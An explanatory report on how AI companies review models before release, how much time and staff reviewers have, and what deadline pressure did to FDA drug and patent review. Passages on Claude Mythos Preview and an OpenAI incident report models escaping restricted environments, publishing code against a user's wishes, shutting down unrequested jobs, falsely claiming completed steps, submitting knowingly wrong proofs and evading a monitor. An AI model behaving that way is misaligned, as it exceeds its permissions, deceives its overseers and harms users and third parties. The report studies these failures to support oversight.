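# Independence and Workload of Internal AI Safety Review

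## How an AI company reviews a model before release

Internal safety review is the assessment, by a company's own staff, of whether an AI model is safe enough to release or to use internally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of large AI models carry out such reviews. Their staff test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, how much AI research it could do without people, and whether it deceives users or works around restrictions. They write up what they find, colleagues criticise the write-up, and an executive decides. Outside experts contribute, but employees of the company that wants to release the model do most of the work. When developers release a model, they report its tests and safety findings in a document called a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude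 Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the company ran most of the tests in-house.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found twelve companies with published policies for this kind of review. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve describe some form of oversight, though the policies differ a good deal in substance.

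### Who takes part

A reviewer is a person or team that produces or criticises the safety assessment. Reviewers include a virologist who tests whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and a colleague who objects that the test was too easy. The decision-maker is the executive or body that approves or refuses a release after the review. At OpenAI, that is the chief executive or someone they designate.

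OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert testing or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Because the group only advises, its members count as reviewers. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

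### One release, step by step

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows the sequence in more detail. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, the company formally had to decide which set of protections the model required. It already had one set, called AI Safety Level 3, in place. Further requirements would apply if the model had crossed either of two thresholds. One concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The other, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher.

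Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 names three teams that began testing the model while it was still in training: one for biology, one for cyber capabilities and a newly formed one called Takeoff Intel. They tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Some had full safety training. The teams also tested "helpful-only" versions without it, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. Different snapshots were strong in different areas, so the teams used the highest score from any snapshot.

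The teams summarised their findings in a Capability Report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised. The report and the critique went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Meanwhile, more evidence arrived, and the company consulted outside experts on the final results. Takeoff Intel issued a final version of the report, and the stress-testing team commented on that too. The officer and the chief executive then determined that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold and could be released under Level 3 protections.

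Those two people could have stopped the release. The testers could write an alarming report and the stress-testing team could criticize a reassuring one, but neither group had a veto in the process Anthropic describes. They could influence the decision only through what they wrote, which is why the rules on who appoints reviewers and who may overrule them, covered in a later section, are so important.

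### When the benchmarks stopped settling the question

Most of Anthropic's tests at the time were "rule-out" tests, in which testers pick a score that any model with the dangerous ability ought to reach. A model that falls short lacks the ability, but one that reaches the score may or may not have it. "Rule-in" tests set a higher bar and are meant to show that a model has the ability. Even with these tests, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive had to weigh all the evidence before declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

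Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the scores used to rule out AI R&D-4. It scored 0.6124 on a set of research tasks modelled on Anthropic's own work, against a threshold of 0.6. It made the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with four times faster for the expert reference solution. It fell short only on the harder versions of a forecasting task and a compiler-writing task. Anthropic described these automated tests as mostly saturated and said it would probably drop them.

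Even numerical results depend on people's choices, such as which scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) to use. When asked to speed up a piece of low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Both results exceeded the task's formal threshold of 100-fold, but only the second exceeded 300-fold, which Anthropic estimated would take a human expert about 40 hours.

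Because benchmarks could no longer settle whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on staff opinion. It asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those five had given other answers that did not fit well with this view, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported a final count of 0 out of 16.

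It was reasonable to go back to people who seemed to have misread the question, but Anthropic reports no such conversation with the eleven who answered "unlikely". Some of them could also have misread it, or become less sure when pressed. Following up with only one side can't move the count in both directions, and here it moved toward the reassuring answer. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many affirmative answers would be too many. It said only that, for a model over the threshold, it would expect many affirmative answers from across most parts of the company.

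Anthropic also had some evidence beyond the survey. Records of internal use showed the model failing at a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff wrote that it lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan when new information came in, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic acknowledged that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". A mistake would also have had smaller consequences than one might expect, because crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only Level 3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared such a document anyway and published it within days of the launch, rating the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

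In biology too, the automated tests for the higher weapons threshold no longer ruled much out, so the reviewers turned to expert testers and to uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to the model. In one trial, the group with access did about twice as well, but the experts who read the resulting plans broadly judged none of them highly creative or likely to succeed. Two months later, in its report on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its capability assessments rely more and more on subjective judgement.

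### Why judgement needs time and independence

A team can rerun an automated test on every new snapshot, but expert judgement takes longer to collect because someone has to recruit people who have used the model enough to hold an informed view, question them, and follow up on answers that make no sense. The biology trials for Opus 4.6 took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and used automated scores to argue that the released model was comparable. The schedule therefore affected the evidence before anyone interpreted it. A review team is overloaded when it has more work than its staff can do to the required standard in the time given. For example, even a capable team is overloaded if it has five days for a trial that needs three weeks.

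Judgement is also easier to influence than a score, and harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see that Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 against a threshold of 0.6 and ask why the company set that result aside. When a colleague softens an opinion in conversation, outsiders learn of it only if the company reports it, as Anthropic did with its survey.

Objectivity is an unbiased state of mind. An objective tester would report the same finding whether it cleared the launch or delayed it. Independence is freedom from control by people who gain from a particular result, and rules on appointment, budget, pay and removal secure it. A stress-testing team has some independence if the executive responsible for the launch can neither dismiss its head nor cut its funds. An employee without such protection may still be objective. Because nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind, companies and regulators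 hope to get objectivity by writing rules about independence, which anyone with access to them can read.

Self-review, in which people judge work that they, their team or their own tools produced, also threatens objectivity. For example, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6.

### Review before internal use and before training

A review timed to the public launch misses the period when only the company has the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that thieves can steal the model or employees can misuse it during this period, and that a model acting as an agent on the company's own systems could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR asked laboratories, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI's framework covers agents used only within the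 company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

Anthropic introduced a check of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Previously, staff could use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They combined the findings into a single recommendation to proceed. Research leadership reviewed it, and internal use began on 24 February. This review process had far fewer steps than the one for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic mentions no separate written critique. The company later found that the 24-hour check had missed the most worrying behaviour, which was discovered only through monitoring of internal use.

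Anthropic then decided not to release Mythos Preview generally because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. A decision-maker can refuse to release a model for reasons that the formal thresholds do not cover.

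The policy had changed by then. Under its third version, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on an overall estimate of risk. It periodically publishes a risk report, in which it assesses the overall risk of its models and justifies its decisions. The system card for each new model then explains whether the model changes that assessment. In-house specialists still write up the findings and colleagues still comment, after which the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model affects the last risk report. By September 2026, Anthropic was also using outside evaluators' results in its launch decisions.

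Some review now happens before the model is finished. Much of a modern model's training uses environments, simulated tasks in which the model earns a reward for success. A badly built environment can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes checking these environments before training for exploitable rewards and for instructions that do not match what the reward encourages. Reviewers found and fixed numerous faults this way. A separate check for tasks in which gaining power or resources would help the model score well found nothing of concern. Anthropic has not measured how many faults the main check misses, but it knows of some. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and reach the internet, where it could download data that let it shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes.

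## How much time and staff internal reviewers have

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many people review a model, how many hours they spend on it, or how many reviews each reviewer handles at once. The public learns about review time from journalists quoting staff, usually unnamed, from the companies' replies, and from occasional details in system cards. Staff who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues, and companies have a reason to defend their schedules, so the most useful facts are those both sides accept.

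### GPT-4o and o3

Both sides accept that OpenAI ran the catastrophic-risk tests on GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, in a single week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, which broke the story, that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

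A representative of the preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed the one-week schedule and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was long enough to complete the tests. The team had expected this, and in the weeks before, it held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The representative had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, and said OpenAI would allocate more time in future.

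The fallback was sensible planning because it let reviewers report a bad result without cancelling the launch, but it did not give the advisory group any more time to read.

That week covered only the Preparedness evaluations. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024. Most of that work came before the launch, and some came after it, while OpenAI was still holding back certain multimedia features. A critic's description of one week of testing and the company's description of nearly four months can therefore both be accurate.

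A year later the Financial Times reported something similar about o3, a model that OpenAI was about to release. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), a summary of that report, eight people had "just days" for evaluations, and the schedule for o3 allowed less than a week. OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and testers found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. The eight also complained that they had too few resources and that tests were run on less advanced versions than the ones OpenAI released. The sources suggested that OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

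Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A spokesperson later told Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, that OpenAI's practices were still "really rigorous" and that talk of reduced testing was not very fair. Neither Heidecke nor the spokesperson gave a number of days.

The o3 figures are weaker evidence than the GPT-4o ones. The eight sources included both OpenAI staff and outside testers, so it is unclear how many days employees had. Better tools could also explain some of the drop from six months, since a team that has automated a test can rerun it in hours. The two-month figure is harder to dismiss. If people had to work with GPT-4 for eight weeks before noticing a dangerous ability, testers who have a week with a stronger model could easily miss one.

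### Accounts from 2026

Most public evidence about reviewers' time in 2026 concerns people outside the companies. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, quotes independent evaluators who sometimes get days with a model when they used to get weeks. Several evaluators often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large test. New tests are also expensive. One evaluation company wanted to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed much of the shortage to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side".

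None of this shows that employees are short of time. They do not depend on goodwill for access, and they can test snapshots while a model is still in training. When an outsider gets three days to test a model, employees may already have spent two months reviewing it, or they may have had no more than three days themselves. But companies, like outside evaluators, struggle to measure models' cyber capabilities because models now score so highly on existing benchmarks, and someone has to spend time building replacements.

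Internal accounts from 2026 are more about pace and caution than hours. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports both the essay and OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Unlike the GPT-4o and o3 sources, Robinson criticized the company under his own name, but he gave no figure for testing time that anyone could check.

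In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. They worry that nobody has a reliable way to control the strongest models, which more reviewers would not necessarily fix. Some also fear that executives will put commercial interests first, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In response, OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back a model even at a commercial cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Schedules at both companies can evidently move, but neither company has described a case where one moved because a reviewer ran out of time.

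### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published details of one internal testing window, the 24-hour check before wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. Only a small group had access to the model during the check.

According to Anthropic, its staff used an automated auditor to test the model in many simulated situations, and then in a variant where researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Staff also checked whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. They replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding agents to see how the model would have responded, and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained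 model) or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys.

The model refused the thefts, even under pressure. In one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, despite finding problems. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side-task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and it knowingly submitted wrong proofs to hard mathematical problems.

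The monitoring that later exposed the worst behaviour found a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) describe several in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*: the model escaped from a restricted environment and advertised the exploit on public websites, posted internal code publicly against the user's wishes, and shut down more jobs than a user had asked.

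Anthropic called the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks and gave several reasons why it missed these incidents. The automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long working sessions, where the incidents occurred. Limiting access to a small group exposed the model to fewer kinds of task than ordinary use would. Some of the behaviour was also rare, so testers would have needed many transcripts to see it. The 24-hour limit encouraged people to focus on the most blatant failures.

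A longer window would have helped with only some of this. Anthropic's monitoring later found the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Testers need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000. More time or computing power would allow a larger sample, but it wouldn't make a simulated session realistic. The auditor could have run for a month without producing the conditions in which the model misbehaved.

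Anthropic's retrospective also concluded that staff should rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot so that they do not spend the testing window fixing faulty test software. OpenAI's preparedness team had done such dry runs for GPT-4o two years earlier. Anthropic still considers the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili accept that testing before deployment remains necessary, but would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This would catch more of what a short test misses. It would also keep reviews open after launch, so the people monitoring one model would have less time to review the next.

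The 24 hours were a small part of the total. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out on 7 April, and Anthropic said the whole alignment assessment took "many hundreds of hours of expert time". That is a substantial effort, since 400 hours is ten working weeks for one person, and it excludes the separate biology and cyber testing. Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that late in its evaluations it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

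### How often new models arrive

The dates of system cards give a rough idea of how often reviewers have to start again. Anthropic published cards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April. A shared card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, followed on 9 June, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. Anthropic dated its Opus 5 card 24 July. In September it published one card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one for Opus 5.5 and one for Sonnet 5.5, and in October it published one for Haiku 5.5.

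That makes eight cards in nine months. Anthropic also released Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in this period, for a total of at least ten models, or about one every four weeks. The April and June cards are 63 days apart and the June and July cards are 45 days apart, but the other releases may have made the real intervals shorter. The reviews were also unevenly spaced, and three must have finished within weeks of each other in September.

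OpenAI's record is harder to count because the company often reviews a new model as an amendment to an old one. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (11 December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2 with safety measures largely the same as those for the two models before it. The safety overview for GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks edits to company web pages. By late autumn, the eight newest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included cards for a cybersecurity model, an image generator and a voice model, and four of the eight were updates or addenda to earlier cards. Two of those updates date from October. Most of the other entries are undated, so the intervals between them can't be calculated reliably from the list.

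Counting cards can also miss releases. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. According to Obsolete, the company had also launched Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

A new model does not always need a full review. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it tested Haiku 5.5 for biological risk with automated tests alone, without the experts and volunteers it uses for stronger models. It concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5, which was more capable on most tests, had not reached them. This saves a great deal of work and is reasonable as long as the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters. However, Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic judged that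 Haiku's other weaknesses outweighed this result, but making that judgment still took staff time.

Testing the strongest models now takes more work. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolation, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Reviewers who test such a model have to contain and monitor it as well as score it.

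### Computing power and people

Tests need computing power as well as staff. To compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often each model's behaviour triggered a warning. A team with less computing power would have to use a smaller sample and would see fewer rare failures.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a research team that would work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to Lawfare, the company publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved Superalignment that month. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had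 received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing resources, on the oldest hardware.

If both percentages refer to the same total, Superalignment got between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI has not published the actual allocation. Superalignment did long-term research and did not decide whether particular models were safe to release, so its shortage is little direct evidence about reviewers' resources. It does show that outsiders can't rely on a promise of resources they have no way to check.

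OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risk, has had at least three heads. OpenAI set up the team in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry and reassigned him in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left the post the following spring, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team in February 2026 and had moved to other work by August. OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that it disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026.

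The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, but an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, a technology news site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber.

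TNW sees a case for having analysts sit beside the engineers, since they learn about a model sooner and a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But no single team then has the whole picture, including the total workload. If a biology lead and a cyber lead are each two weeks behind, each delay may look manageable, even if the same launch depends on both leads. Repeated reorganisation probably takes time as well, because people have to relearn who does what. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI they could never tell what the company had promised on safety or who was working on it.

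Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported one former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence) had left by August 2024. The estimate covers researchers as well as reviewers and is now more than two years old. OpenAI has since hired, reorganised and lost more people. There is no public figure for the number of reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic today, or for the ratio of reviewers to releases.

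### When the work exceeds the staff

The figures that companies do not publish are the ones needed to tell whether a team is overloaded. The calculation itself is short:

load = (reviews per week × reviewer-weeks per review) ÷ number of reviewers

A reviewer-week is one person's work for one week. Suppose a team of six handles every safety review at a company, including those for product updates and internal models, and each review takes four reviewer-weeks. The team can finish 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 reviews a week. If the company schedules two launches a week, the reviews require 2 × 4 = 8 reviewer-weeks of work each week, or 133% of the team's capacity. These numbers are invented, and no developer has released the figures needed to do this calculation for a real team.

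At a 133% load, the backlog grows by half a review every week. After twelve weeks, six reviews are waiting, and the whole team would need four weeks with no new work to clear them. If launches can't be delayed, each review has to shrink from four reviewer-weeks to three, which leaves a quarter of the work undone. The next section covers how people choose what to drop and how that affects their judgement. The company could instead employ eight reviewers or launch less often. It could also give some models a lighter review, as Anthropic did with Haiku. If one of the two weekly reviews takes four reviewer-weeks and the other takes one, the load falls to 83%.

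Launches often come close together, and some reviews take twice as long because they find something unexpected, so it is not safe to assume that a load of 83% is comfortable or that 95% is efficient. Reviewers cannot use a quiet week to get ahead, since they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The team can catch up only by using its spare capacity, and at high load it has very little.

The table shows the effect for the same six people, assuming they work on one review at a time, so that an average review takes two-thirds of a week. The average wait is load ÷ (1 − load), multiplied by the average time per review, which is the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and widely varying job lengths. The last column shows how long the team needs to recover if three extra reviews arrive at once and later work arrives at a steady rate.

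| Launches per week | Load | Average wait before a review starts | Time to clear three extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1.2 | 80% | 2.7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1.35 | 90% | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1.425 | 95% | 12.7 weeks | 40 weeks |

Raising the team's load from 80% to 95% adds less than one launch a month but makes the average wait almost five times as long. At 100% the team has no spare capacity, so it never recovers from a delay. The exact waits depend on how irregular the work is. If every review took the same time, the waits would halve, and if launches also came at perfectly regular intervals, no queue would form until the load passed 100%. AI development is much less regular than that, as Anthropic's September shows. Anthropic also had a backlog of training environments awaiting review in 2026, which a later section describes.

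A team's overall load can also seem manageable while one member is overloaded, because a virologist and a network-security expert cannot do each other's work. Suppose one of the six reviewers is the only biologist and every review needs a week of biology. At 1.2 launches a week, the team's load is 80%, but the biologist's is 120%. Hiring another security expert would lower the team's load to 69% but leave the biologist's at 120%.

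## What time pressure does to the quality of review

When a team has more reviews than it can finish properly, it has to drop some of the work. No published study has measured what safety reviewers at AI companies drop, or how many faults they miss as a result. Researchers have studied the same problem in other jobs where trained people judge thousands of similar cases. The best evidence concerns drug regulators and patent examiners, and several 2026 studies cover programmers who check AI-written code.

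Difficult cases take longer to review, so they are more likely to be unfinished when a deadline arrives. This complicates studies of hurried review, because bad decisions made just before a deadline may result from haste or from the difficulty of the cases.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency had no fixed time limit until 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let it charge companies fees in return for accepting deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest (ten from 1997). It had to meet the deadline for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

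In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

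The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the agency had missed many itself. He also released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the rate for near-deadline drugs from almost five times the rate for the others to three times.

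Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 to 18 percentage points. The small counts are also why a dispute over four or five warnings mattered. Removing five of the 13 near-deadline drugs from the list would have lowered that group's rate to 9%, and chance could easily have produced the remaining gap.

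*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more years of data and first showed that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month, then moved to the tenth after 1997.

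They then examined 337 drugs. For those approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Withdrawals are rare, so the larger figure depends on very few drugs. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, how many drugs already treated the condition, and how many approvals the manufacturer had previously won. It could not adjust for how worried the reviewers were about a drug, which is the most obvious reason for a review to run late.

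In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on that paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 article, so the agency's side had a stake in the result, but it had also been right about some of the earlier errors. It is well established that approvals peak before deadlines, and plausible but not settled that this causes harm.

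### Busy Decembers

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looks at time pressure that doesn't come from legal deadlines. It reports that regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, although no rule requires it. December accounted for about 15% of approvals in the US and 21% in the other countries studied. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a yearly target would have produced a peak then instead. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before the holidays.

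Drugs approved in December had roughly 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The 95% interval runs from no difference to about 50% more in the United States, and from 6% to 32% more in the European Union. The pattern was stronger in busier Decembers. When December's share of the year's US approvals rose by nine percentage points, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects.

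Harder cases do not seem to explain this. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the US result held after adjusting for the size of a drug's market, which matters because a popular drug attracts more reports. Manufacturers also did not appear to time their submissions so that their worst drugs would be reviewed in December. Drugs due for a decision in December based on their submission dates, whenever the decision actually came, had no more adverse effects than others. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reported adverse effects in the United States but not in the European Union, which does not celebrate the holiday.

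Cohen and colleagues had no dates for rejected drugs, so they could not tell whether regulators were working through too many applications or trying to raise a low yearly total of approvals. The difference matters for AI companies because hiring more reviewers would ease an excessive workload but would not remove pressure to approve.

All these drug studies include only approved drugs, so they could not detect good drugs that hurried regulators rejected. They therefore also leave open which way hurried regulators err. There are reasons to expect a lean towards approval. Approvals are visible achievements, while nobody sees the injuries that a refusal prevented. Manufacturers, and sometimes patients, protest against refusals straight away, but the harm from a bad approval can take years to appear. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just sends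 the work back to the manufacturer, at little risk to the agency's reputation.

A hurried reviewer can also approve a drug that deserves approval, but at too high a dose or without a warning about a dangerous combination. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that much of the harm from deadlines comes from errors like these, because staff settle labels and risk-management plans at the end of a review. The comparable work in an AI release is choosing safeguards after the capability tests are finished.

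### Patent examiners who get fewer hours

The strongest evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and reduces that number with most promotions. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small technical groups, so the inventions do not become simpler as examiners are promoted.

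Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed nearly 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so a naturally lenient examiner could not distort the result. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time for each application fell by about half, the share of applications an examiner granted rose by 18.6 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 21). When they estimated the effect of years of experience separately, the rise was 10.3 points (about 8 to 12.5). Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications.

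Promotion changes more than the hours examiners get for each application, so Frakes and Wasserman tested other explanations for the rise in grant rates. The share of applications an examiner granted jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the same grade, whereas growing generosity with experience would have produced a steady climb. After nine years at GS-14, the share was more than five percentage points lower than on arrival. Pay rises within a grade did not produce similar jumps. Grant rates also rose at promotions that left supervision unchanged, before examiners gained the right to sign off their own decisions, so carelessness under weaker supervision does not explain those earlier rises.

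A higher grant rate could be an improvement if junior examiners are too strict. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards and spend more on each application. After examiners received a promotion that cut their time per application, the US patents they granted were less likely to have also been granted by those offices. This suggests that some of the extra patents were mistakes, at least among inventions important enough for their owners to seek protection on three continents.

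With less time, the examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness. An obviousness rejection takes longer than most other objections because the examiner usually has to find several older documents and explain why a competent engineer would have combined them.

Under US law, a patent application counts as valid until the examiner gives reasons against it, and a notice of approval needs almost no justification. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a document that justifies rejection therefore has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman predicted for this reason that errors would lean towards approval. The next section discusses approval by default at AI companies.

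### Programmers who review AI-written code

Developers now face similar time pressure because AI tools have made it much faster to write code than to check it. At most software companies, a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it enters the main codebase. The colleague can comment, ask for revisions or approve it.

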